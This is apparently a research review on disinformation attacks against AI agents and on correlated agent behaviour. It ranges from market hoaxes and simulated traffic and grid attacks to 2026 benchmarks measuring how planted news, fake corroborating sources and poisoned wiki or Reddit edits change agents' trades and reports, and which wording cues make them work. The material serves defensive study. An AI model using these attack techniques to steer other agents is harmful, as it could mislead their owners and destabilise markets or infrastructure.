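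*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, a Wall Street Journal article (Rogow, 2013), also blames a program, one that searched for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". According to the programmers and traders Rogow interviewed, it may have belonged to a fairly small firm, which regulators had not identified. A 15-second delay doesn't rule this out, since the program could have received the tweet through a slow feed. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the commentary on the event, warns that the event's speed and the secrecy of the algorithms make causal claims difficult. Hunsader and Rogow do agree that programs that followed prices made the fall worse. In Franklin and colleagues' terms, this was an interdependence cascade, and many of the sellers may never have processed the tweet.

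Rogow reports that some other traders' systems checked tweets against dozens of variables, including the tweet's location and reports from other verified sources. When nothing confirmed the explosions, automatic switches stopped these systems from trading. So automated trading on news did not by itself make a firm vulnerable, even with 2013 technology.

The hoax also moved money between traders. *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) uses Toronto Stock Exchange records to compare fast and slow firms that post standing offers to buy and sell shares. When prices move suddenly, these firms lose money on any offer they don't cancel in time. Immediately after the tweet, the faster firms withdrew their offers, while the slower ones traded at outdated prices. The faster firms then returned with new prices and took more of the profitable trades that followed. Prices recovered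 within minutes, but the slower firms did not get their losses back. An AI agent that has to wait for a language model to finish reasoning would probably be among the slower traders.

### The 2010 Flash Crash, which needed no hoax

A far larger crash, on May 6, 2010, began with a real order to sell. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes how the Dow fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes before recovering. The regulators' joint report, which TraderPlanet reprints in part, traces the crash to a mutual fund company that set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall.

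The company used an algorithm that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If other traders respond to such selling by passing contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster, even though no new long-term buyers have arrived. During the crash, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

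CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed that this order was to blame. It said the order made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in the contract, and less than 9% while the algorithm was selling (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart* (2010), he pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that buyers were already scarce when the order arrived.

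Franklin and colleagues use this crash as their model of a cascade. It supports their claim that automated reactions can feed on each other until prices bear no relation to value. It doesn't show that a false story could start a cascade of that size, since the trigger in 2010 was an actual sale of $4.1 billion. The market's condition may have mattered as much as the trigger. In 2013 the Dow had risen 1% on good company results before the tweet appeared, and it then fell about a seventh as many points as in 2010. Two crashes can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an attack would do more damage on a day when the market is already weak.

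### False reports on roads

Outside financial markets, the evidence comes mainly from surveys and simulations. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) studied how someone could jam a city by lying to its drivers, without tampering with cars or traffic lights. In a divergence attack, fake accident alerts or road signs divert drivers from certain streets onto surrounding ones. In a convergence attack, a false advertisement draws drivers to one place, as in a congestion trap.

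Waniek and colleagues first asked people how likely they were to react, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89% rated their likelihood of changing route at 6 or more, and 55% rated their likelihood of forwarding the message that high. For a sign saying that the road ahead was closed, 97% of 1,000 people rated their likelihood of obeying it at 6 or more. The figure for a message about a one-day sale at the retailer Target was lower, at 50%. People may overstate such intentions in a survey, so the researchers simulated a range of response rates.

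They also asked how an attacker who can target only a few streets should choose them. Finding the most disruptive set is NP-complete even in a simplified model where cars don't slow each other down, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. Finding the fewest streets that would cause a chosen amount of disruption is also intractable, and unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always get as close to the best answer as the attacker likes.

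These proofs offer a city only limited protection, because they concern the hardest possible cases and an attacker can settle for a good choice instead of the best one. Waniek and colleagues used a simple procedure that finds the shortest route between every pair of points on the map, targets the street that lies on the most routes, sets those routes aside and repeats. It requires a street map but no information about the day's traffic.

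Researchers tested the procedure in a simulation of Chicago with more than five million trips a day and ten targets, counting each direction of a street separately. When half the drivers followed the false alerts, 9.3% of drivers had longer trips and 7.3% had shorter ones. With randomly chosen targets, about 5.5% lost time and about as many gained it. Tripling the share of drivers who followed the alerts, from a quarter to three quarters, increased the number of trips that took at least an hour longer roughly 27-fold, from about 1,100 to about 29,300, which was still under 1% of all trips.

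Waniek and colleagues then compared targets spread across the city with targets concentrated in the Loop, Chicago's business district. When three quarters of drivers followed the alerts, the concentrated attack added about 6,500 vehicles a day to the busier streets within 50 metres of a target, and the spread-out attack added about 5,900. At 100 metres, the concentrated attack added 2,300 and the spread-out attack 5,300. But the concentrated attack reached farther overall, with considerable effects up to 2 kilometres from the nearest target. Waniek and colleagues suggest that targets close together may reinforce each other. The false sale at a downtown Target store had a more local effect, causing heavy traffic near the store but almost no delay for most trips that stayed at least a kilometre away.

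The simulated drivers choose the shortest route by distance and never change it when they meet a jam. Real drivers with navigation apps often would, which could spread out the traffic and reduce the damage, but an attacker could then target the app as well. *Ghost Riders* (2018), by Gang Wang and colleagues, demonstrated this on Waze, an app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. They used software to imitate cars and report false jams and accidents, and Waze then changed the route it suggested for their own test trips. They ran the tests on quiet roads when traffic was light to avoid affecting real drivers. A single fake device could be enough, but the method also worked with large numbers of them, which makes it a Sybil attack.

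The fake cars are a closer parallel to an attack on AI agents than the text messages, because the app interprets the false data once for all its users, while each driver who gets a text message decides whether to believe it. Waniek and colleagues recommend that every navigation app let drivers near a reported accident check whether it is real, and they name Waze as the only widely used app that already did this. Fake cars weaken this defence, because an attacker with enough of them could confirm a false accident as easily as report one.

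### False discounts on electricity

Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, applied the same idea to electricity the year before. In their scenario, a fake text message offers households in London half-price electricity from 8 to 10 in the evening. People who believe it shift electricity use, such as charging an electric car, into those hours, when demand is already high. If enough do, power lines overload and shut down.

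This study also models who believes the message and who forwards it. Raman and colleagues asked 5,124 people to rate how likely they were to do each, and converted the ratings into probabilities in three ways to allow for exaggeration. Someone who answered 5 out of 10 has a 50% chance of acting if the answer is taken at face value, and 12.5% under the conversion that discounts it most. They then assigned these probabilities to the members of simulated social networks of a million people. In one version of the model, each copy of the message a person receives has a separate chance of persuading them. In the other, a person acts only after receiving a certain number of copies.

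When the attacker messaged 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of the whole population acted on the offer, depending on the assumptions. In a heavily loaded grid where 15% of residents' cars were electric, this cut power to between 5.6% and 100% of residents. The study shows a citywide blackout is possible under some assumptions, but provides little evidence of how likely it is. The attacker would also have to text close to three million Londoners before anyone raised the alarm.

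Spare capacity mattered a great deal, as the cash reserve did in the bank example. In a case where 17% of people acted on the message, 35.4% of consumers lost power if each line could carry 10% more than its usual peak, 5.9% if it could carry 15% more, and 1.4% if it could carry 20% more. The response rate might be far higher among AI agents that manage home energy. An agent told to charge the car whenever power is cheapest would have reason to accept every such offer, unless it checked with the supplier first. This is an extrapolation, because Raman and colleagues did not study such agents.

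### How far the comparison with influence campaigns holds

An influence campaign, or information operation, is an organised effort to change what a population believes, often by a government that hides its role. Like a systemic trap, it places misleading content where many will read it. If such campaigns usually fail, attacks on AI agents might seem unlikely to achieve much either.

There is good evidence that some influence campaigns fail. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked US Twitter users' survey answers to the posts from Russian influence accounts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their method could have missed small effects, or indirect ones that came through press coverage of the campaign.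 Most content also fails to spread. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of a billion cases of online sharing, in which the vast majority ended with the original broadcast or one step later, so they let their fake discount travel only one step.

But an attack meant to change what people do doesn't have to change their minds for long. Waniek and colleagues distinguish such attacks, which aim to change behaviour within a limited time, from campaigns to influence a society's long-term decisions. The investors who sold Emulex had to believe the release for only a few minutes, and Jakob could take his profit even though the truth came out the same morning. A voter who hears a false story in September has weeks before the election to forget it or learn that it was wrong. Market hoaxes are therefore a better guide to attacks on AI agents than election campaigns are.

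Hoaxes have also become easier to carry out. Jakob had worked for the company he deceived, and the hoaxers of 2013 needed control of the Associated Press's account. By 2023, a generated image and some accounts with paid badges were enough to get a false report of an explosion onto national television in India. However, the small effect on prices suggests that traders find easily produced stories from doubtful sources less convincing.

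Comparing agents with people misleads most when it treats a population of agents like a population of people. Suppose 10,000 people read a false report, and each independently has a 10% chance of acting on it. About 1,000 will act, and the number will almost never be below 900 or above 1,100. Suppose instead that 10,000 agents use the same model and always make the same choice as each other, with a 10% chance that it is the choice the attacker wants. The average is still 1,000, but in any one attack either all the agents act or none do. A service that can handle 2,000 extra requests would cope with the people but would fail one time in ten with the agents. An attacker who could try ten stories, each with an independent 10% chance of working, would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real agents probably fall between these extremes.

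Sharing also matters less when the readers are agents. A rumour spreads among people when readers choose to pass it on, but agents that all monitor the same feed can read a story without anyone sharing it. The attacker still has to get the story into that feed, which a news service did for Jakob.

People can also learn from earlier hoaxes. Traders may have become more suspicious by 2023, which would help explain the quick recovery before any official denial, though an unfamiliar image was also easier to doubt than a tweet from the Associated Press. An agent that starts a new model call for each decision won't remember last week's hoax unless its developer has stored a record of it. But a developer who discovers the problem can update every copy of the agent at once, which nobody can do with human traders.

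The remaining difference is that people can pause before acting, but this helps less than Wang and Saxena suggest. They argue that autonomy removes a human check, since a supervised trading desk had three minutes to question the tweet in 2013, while an agent takes a position on its own. The market, however, reached its lowest point within those three minutes. Adam Sussman, head of research at the consultancy Tabb Group, told the Associated Press that professional investors would have looked for the same news from Bloomberg or Thomson Reuters before selling. In Rogow's account, the programs that did not trade during the crash made a similar check automatically. Developers can also make an AI agent wait for confirmation, but its owner will then react later than others when the bad news is true.

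## Experiments on single agents: what makes an agent act on a planted claim

To estimate what a false report would do to thousands of agents, we first need to know how often it changes one agent's decision. Wang and Saxena's benchmark, from October 2026, measures this for stock trading. They first recorded what their agent did with each of 15 US stocks when it saw only genuine information. It bought five and did not trade the other ten. They then added a fabricated item to its news and ran it again, counting the attack as a success if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

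The researchers wrote 62 short texts, some based on a persuasion technique and others on a type of event, and recorded about 10,000 decisions. When they reran the agent 150 times without any of these texts, its decision never changed, so chance does not explain the results.

| What the planted text contained | Trials in which the decision changed |
|---|---|
| An invented event, such as an arrest | 79% |
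| A panel of invented price indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claim that investors' mood has changed | 51% |
| Instructions to the agent (average of four kinds) | 14% |

The figure for instructions includes attempts at tool misuse, which could not work because the agent had no tools. Without those attempts, the figure rises to 16%. The one-sided selections also resemble instructions, since the agent was told to decide on that evidence alone. Leaving them out would raise the average for planted evidence from 62% to 64%, so the contrast remains after both corrections.

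Two invented events, a chief executive's arrest and a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Wang and Saxena had not tested either story on the agent beforehand. The arrest story still worked every time when mixed with 240 other headlines, though these were general market news and none contradicted it. A story about one company changed trades in another only 7% of the time, so an attacker would need a separate post for each stock.

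Any changed decision counts as a success, so some successes might come from an agent that has become erratic. Wang and Saxena checked this for the texts based on events. Of 543 changed decisions, 87% went in the direction the text was meant to push, and most of the rest were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news.

A more serious gap is that the agent owned no shares in the main tests, so a decision to sell would add to a price fall only if its broker let it sell short. Wang and Saxena also tested an agent that already owned the stock, but it was going to sell anyway, so the test could not show an attack changing its decision. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on whether a false arrest report makes an agent sell shares it would otherwise have kept, which the crash in the trading example requires.

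### Why the agent breaks no rule

An agent told to act on news is following its instructions even when it sells on a false report. Adding "act only on true reports" to those instructions would not help much, because the agent would have to judge the truth from the text of the report. A rule helps only if it refers to something the agent can check, such as a company filing or a second outlet with its own reporter.

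Wang and Saxena's own agent is a less clear example than they suggest. Its instructions mainly tell it to follow the price trend and mention news as a reason to trade in only one of three risk settings. If a headline makes it drop a purchase that fits the trend, it is arguably giving news more weight than its owner asked for.

### Credibility cues

Small changes in wording could make the arrest story fail. When Wang and Saxena removed either the attribution to investigators or the words that made the story sound urgent, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the text still reported the arrest. In high-scoring stories, adding that the reports were unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

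The evidence for this is thin. The fall to 0% comes from one story about one stock, with five runs for each change of wording. Wang and Saxena also treat a mention of a trading halt as a credibility cue, but a halt is itself news that a trader would want to know.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, found a related effect in fact-checking agents. They replaced some of an agent's search results with false text in one of three styles. Text in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most. When the agents gave a verdict, it was wrong 55% of the time after this text, compared with 42% after formal text full of citations and 37% after text that read like a rumour.

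Zhan and colleagues also compared cautious and confident wordings of the same claims. The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. Two of the five models account for the whole difference, so the effect may not be general. If it is, it would hurt honest sources, because careful reporters hedge and liars don't need to.

The way information is presented can change what an agent does, even when every fact is correct. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a test in which pricing agents changed their prices after a rival altered only how the market data was presented.

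*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about sources. Lu and Zhang built three forecasting agents that search 17.4 million news articles and then estimate the probability of an event. A single planted article flipped 56% of the forecasts it could have moved across the 50% line. Five articles about the cryptocurrency company Tether raised the estimated chance of its insolvency from 15% to 95%. The effect was the same whether the articles were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website.

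Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent pays attention to sources that a forecaster ignores. A simpler explanation for both results may be that the models respond to how well sourced a text sounds and hardly at all to who published it. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher's label, and their systems summarise each article before making a forecast, so the summaries may have left out the label. The articles all quoted named officials and gave precise figures, whichever label they carried. A model that responds this way would suit an attacker, who can name any source in a post but cannot easily publish through Reuters.

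Three facts weaken the forecasting result somewhat. Lu and Zhang used small models. Five neutral articles on the same topic also pushed 30% of forecasts above the threshold, compared with 74% for five slanted articles. Even without an attack, all three systems scored worse than they would have by giving every event a 15% chance.

### What the agent was about to do

The same planted text can succeed or fail depending on the agent's plans. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the panel of invented price indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to do nothing, and 12% when it was about to buy. They explain that a fake panel can prompt a trade when the agent had planned none, but cannot overturn a purchase that the real indicators support.

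However, the panels were written to look like signals to buy. An agent that was already buying had little reason to change its decision, so the 12% isn't good evidence of resistance. The two groups also contained different companies, and success varied widely within them. The agent had planned to leave both Microsoft and Amazon alone, yet planted evidence changed 34% of its decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon.

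Invented events worked in both situations, with 69% success when the agent was about to do nothing and 100% when it was about to buy. Good news generally worked better than bad news. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. This is probably because an agent with no shares can respond to good news by buying but has nothing to sell after bad news.

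Instructing the agent to trade only when highly confident helped only in some cases. The agent ignored every attack on three stocks it had planned to leave alone, but attacks on two stocks it had planned to buy still succeeded 70% of the time.

### Newer models

The main agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Wang and Saxena chose it because a trader who wants to act on news before others needs a fast, cheap model. They then repeated five of their strongest attacks on larger models.

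GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of trials, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators and the fake agreement between sources, but invented events still succeeded 93% of the time. According to Wang and Saxena, a better model can compare a fake indicator with the real ones it sees, but has nothing to check an invented event, such as an arrest, against.

GPT-5 doesn't fit this explanation well. Attacks on it succeeded 45% of the time overall, but invented events succeeded only 43% of the time and the fake indicators 60%. It ignored the arrest story for two stocks it did not own, but the story reversed its decision in 33% to 100% of runs for three stocks that Wang and Saxena describe it as already holding. This comparison is the closest Wang and Saxena come to testing whether an agent sells shares because of a false report. The sample is small, and GPT-5's answers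 vary between runs even without an attack, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation.

The way researchers present the planted text can also hide a weakness. In most of these tests, Wang and Saxena put the text under a label that marked it as adversarial, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed, Sonnet 4.6 changed 46% of its decisions, and the other three models in that test changed between 60% and 72%.

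Zhan and colleagues also repeated the test on newer models, with false text in half of the search results. The average rate of wrong verdicts was 42.5%, down from 58% for the older models, and ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The attacker in these tests controls what the agent's tools return, and so has more power than an attacker who can only post online. Zhan and colleagues also tried an attack that could waste agents' time without persuading them of anything, in which invented research papers cite each other in a circle. The newer models followed these citations in 73% of runs, and on average about a third of the papers they looked up were fake.

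A third test gave very different results. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked agents on 13 models to recommend products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and planted pages promoting a particular brand. The agents recommended that brand in 31% of cases on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

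So the same Claude model went wrong in 0%, 26% and 46% of cases in three tests. The tests count different things, and it takes much less for an agent to change a trade than to endorse an unknown brand. Still, they show that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another. A model that resists false claims can also reject true ones. In another test, agents recommended software add-ons for other agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a genuine platform in 8 of 10 cases when there was no attack. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, by contrast, accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases.

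None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026. The results from 2025 and early 2026 models suggest that newer ones resist better on average, but they don't show the problem disappearing.

### Fake corroboration

An agent that looks for a second source can still be fooled, because one person can write all the sources, as in a Sybil attack. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agents already give weight to agreement between sources but are poor at judging whether the sources are independent. One page from an invented institution succeeded 14% of the time, three apparently unrelated pages 25%, and three pages that cited one another 37%. Repeating the same source did not help the attacker. Instructions hidden in a page's code almost never worked, with an average success rate of 0.3% across the 13 models.

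Lu and Zhang tested a defence that makes a separate forecast from each article and takes the middle value. With one planted article, 18% of forecasts flipped, not far above the roughly 12% that flip by chance. With five, the planted articles often outnumbered the real ones, and 52% flipped. A list of approved publishers completely stopped articles from unknown websites, but failed when the attacker labelled an article with an approved publisher's name. The list needs proof of origin that an attacker can't forge, such as a digital signature.

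Some agents fail to check claims that their models could have recognised as false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, studied agents that search the web at length and write a report. They used only misleading documents that five models, each with access to a search engine, had all identified as misleading. Placing one such document among an agent's sources raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to 55% on average. The open-source agents ran on three of the same five models, which could detect the falsehood when asked to look for it but often didn't during a longer task. Telling the agents to verify important claims, or having another agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

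These experiments put the planted text directly among the material an agent could find, so they don't measure how hard it is to get text there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), suggests that it can be easy. Research agents that answer different questions on a topic often rely on the same few pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, so a single edit can reach many users. Adding as few as 13 words to one of these pages could be enough for the text to turn up in 57% to 76% of searches on a topic and for 38% to 51% of the reports to cite it. Ignoring such sites blocks the attack but makes the reports worse.

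### Dividing the decision among several agents

Developers often split a trading decision among agents with different roles. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks, using one planted text for each technique. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of these trials.

Debate made almost no difference. Three analysts assessed the stock, exchanged views over two rounds and passed the discussion to a trader, which changed its decision 74% of the time. Wang and Saxena think the exchange made the planted story look like a consensus. In a hierarchical pipeline, three analysts instead reported to an agent that combined their views into one assessment for the trader, and the rate fell to 9%. In a simple chain from news analyst to risk evaluator to trader, the rate was 28%.

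The planted story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, even in the hierarchical pipeline. The trader usually did not act on it because it received a cautious summary instead of the story itself. All three analysts read the same feed, so the summary did not provide independent corroboration. Without an attack, the pipeline traded about as often as the single agent. Wang and Saxena did not test it on a genuine arrest, however, so it may also ignore real emergencies.

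Design also made a difference in *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which replayed a month of US share prices to two kinds of agent. The agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when fake stories were added. The agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with the fake stories. Yan and colleagues say the fixed sequence partly shielded that agent, but their comparison doesn't include a run of it without fake news, so we can't tell how much the fake stories reduced its return.

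How much each agent put at risk is more informative. While reading fake news, the flexible agent at one point had 77% of its portfolio in a single stock. The other never went above 19% and on average invested only about a quarter of its money. Yan and colleagues attribute its stability to these limits rather than an ability to recognise false stories. Wang and Saxena propose deliberately capping how far one unverified report can change an agent's position. Such a cap could reduce the damage even when the agent believes the story, but they did not measure its effect.

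### What a changed decision costs

Changing an agent's decisions doesn't necessarily lose its owner money. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted subtly altered news every day for 60 days in a simulation using 2023 Bitcoin prices. The method learned from the agent's reactions and could also alter part of its instructions, so it assumes a stronger attacker than Wang and Saxena do. It changed 27% of the agent's decisions, or 18% when the agent also received a summary of recent price patterns. The agent's return fell only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other methods changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 53%.

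Wang and Saxena found something similar when they ran their agent over two months of real prices. A single false story changed the value of a $10,000 account by little more than ordinary market noise. The attacker controlled the agent's trades, but whether those trades made money depended on how prices moved. Daily false good news left the accounts an average of $1,309 better off, mainly because one stock rose sharply, while daily false bad news cost them $309.

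Losses can be larger. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that another team altered headlines on a single day with look-alike letters and hidden text, and that annual returns fell by 3.7 percentage points on average and 17.7 at worst.

All of these tests use historical prices, which the agent's own trades cannot move. This is a fair simplification for one small account, but it leaves out the main harm in a crash, where each sale lowers the price for everyone else. The size of that effect depends on how many other agents sell at the same time.

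## Experiments on similarity: whether AI agents make the same choice at the same time

Wang and Saxena expect agents with the same news feed and similar rules to sell together, so a false story would be more likely to make either nearly all of them sell or almost none. Other researchers have tested how similar agents' choices are.

Agents can make the same trade because they react alike to the same report or because they copy trades they see others make. An experiment on copying is a poor test of shared reactions, and much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence arises because some experiments test one cause and some test the other.

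### Copies that get in each other's way

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to answer 12 open-ended questions, such as naming any city in the world. Some only had to give a valid answer, some would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and some would earn one for giving a different answer.

| Reward | People who agreed | Copies of one model | Different models |
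|---|---|---|---|
| For any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| For matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| For differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models make the same choice far more often than people do, even when they have no reason to. When matching means losing the reward, copies of the same model still match 27% of the time on average. Gemma 3 27B raises this average because its copies match 93% of the time. Without it, the average is about 23%. DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate, at 11%.

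The models usually understood the task. When they explained their reasoning, most planned to pick something obscure, but copies of the same model often picked the same thing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry across roughly 53,000 rounds of simpler games. Copies did well when both players gained by making the same choice and badly when they had to make different ones. Results for pairs did not carry over neatly to larger teams, so we can't predict from either study how thousands of agents would behave.

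*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the symmetry trap. In one test, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls without communicating, and an agent could collect a ball only if the other did not reach for it too. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never finished. Both agents reached for the same ball, failed, switched their choices in the same way and collided again. Naming one "leader" and the other "follower" made no difference, because the names did not determine which balls each agent should collect.

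Asking each agent to predict the other's choice helped, but the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to choose different balls, which is when they mattered most. When both agents had to choose the same ball, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time.

These results weaken one of the protections that theory offers, drivers' ability to anticipate a crowd and avoid it. Anticipating the crowd helps only if some drivers switch roads and others stay after reading the same report, but copies of one model may all switch or all stay.

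### When a better model becomes a handicap

In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time. Those on the less crowded side win a point, and the rest lose one. Everyone can see which side won in recent rounds. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the game to study how much a player gains from a better model when many competitors use it too.

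Suppose the weaker agents lean slightly towards one side, each choosing it with probability 1/2 + e. The stronger agents detect this and choose the other side with probability q. Let f be the stronger agents' share of the population.

On average, each weaker agent adds (1/2 + e) − (1/2 − e) = 2e to the favoured side's lead, and each stronger agent takes away q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The lead per agent is therefore

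2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f

and it disappears when the stronger agents' share reaches

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1).

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In a population of about 1,000 agents, if 200 are stronger, the 800 weaker ones give their favourite side a lead of 160 and the stronger ones reduce it to 40. The other side is still less crowded, so most of the stronger agents win. If 400 are stronger, they turn a lead of 120 into a deficit of 120, so most of them are on the more crowded side and lose. In a large population, the stronger agents' average result drops abruptly at f* from a gain of 0.6 points per round to a loss of 0.6.

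With a more skilled model, the drop starts at a smaller share. If the stronger model predicted the crowd perfectly (q = 1), its users would start to lose at a share of 17%.

This calculation assumes that the stronger agents ignore one another. If they could split between the two sides, they would keep an advantage of 2e/f points per round over the weaker agents. This advantage shrinks as their share grows but never becomes a loss. The result for shares above f* therefore shows whether real models crowd onto the same side or split between the two.

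Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the smaller, weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They estimated e at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from the behaviour of the weaker agents alone and of one stronger agent among them. These values predict f* = 0.14.

| Stronger agents out of 11 | Measured advantage per round | Predicted if they crowd together | Predicted if they spread out |
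|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The advantage vanished at a share of about 0.13, close to the prediction. This match is weak evidence, because the test was so small that the prediction could have fallen anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25. The 0.13 is also interpolated between the results for one agent and two. The single agent's advantage was measured in only three runs and could easily be due to chance. The large loss with six agents is more certain, but six agents that act alike are a majority of 11 whichever side they choose.

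There is little evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro took the crowd into account. It went against the option the weaker agents tended to choose 54% of the time. The theory predicted 60%, and a rule unrelated to the crowd would give 50%. Such a rule would also produce almost the same loss with six agents, 0.28 points.

This finding is more useful to an attacker, because agents that share any rule can crowd onto the same side and lose. The game involved no false information, but a post announcing that one side will be empty could give a shared rule to agents that had none.

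Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that larger models overfilled the bar in the El Farol bar problem 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, in 43 runs with three or four agents. They compare this with agents that each go with a probability equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents. Such agents would overfill the bar 26% of the time with three agents and one place, and 31% with four agents and two places.

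That comparison is a harsh test of the models. Mori and Johnson told them to maximise their own scores, and the scoring rewarded an agent for staying at home when the bar was too full. Players who randomised so that going and staying at home scored equally well on average would overfill the bar 50% and 57% of the time in the same two cases. The smaller models did about as well, and only the larger ones look worse. This difference may not come from size, since the runs also differed in their instructions and in how the agents explored new choices.

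### Whether capable models react more alike

These games reward agents for making different choices from one another. An agent that reads about an arrest mainly has to judge whether the share is worth selling, so a test closer to that situation would measure how similarly models react to the same market information.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market that varied the price trend, the volatility, the analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its real value. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The trades of more capable models, as rated by general tests unrelated to finance, were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

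The correlation also limits what a larger crowd can do. If N agents each have a variance of s² in this leftover behaviour and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(1 − r)s²/N + r·s².

As N grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving only the second. Ross and colleagues estimate that combining any number of such models would only halve the variance, from 0.021 for a single model to about 0.010.

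It's less clear that the models share mistakes. After the price gap is removed, their choices still reflect how they react to the trend and the analysts' views, which were in every description. Two capable models may agree because both use this information consistently, while a weak model responds more erratically. An attacker benefits either way, since a false story works through the models' reaction to visible information. The 21 pairs are also weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because they all come from the same seven models. A sample this small could easily miss an effect of sharing a provider.

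Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one share, in which agents running on the same model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents saw an accurate estimate of the share's value, the price followed the true value more closely as more agents took part. Reacting alike helped because they were all correcting the same error in the price.

The effect reversed when every agent also saw eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI agents trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of trades that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%, which is worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

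This is the most direct evidence that shared false information can turn agents from steadying a market to disrupting it. But the attack was stronger than a single false post. The comments were unanimous and appeared every round, and they were partly instructions because they told the agents to trade on the lower value. Each simulated market also contained only one kind of model, so the experiment could not test whether a mixture would have been safer.

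### Why models herded less than people

An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a study of 32 finance professionals in London with AI agents instead. The participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and all earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding means ignoring the hint and joining the majority.

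In one version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades and a trader always does best by following the hint. The AI agents followed it in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price adjusts too slowly, so a trader sometimes does better by joining the crowd. The AI agents followed their hints in 97% of these decisions and the professionals in 51%. The AI agents never herded in either version, and when they ignored a hint, they traded against the crowd.

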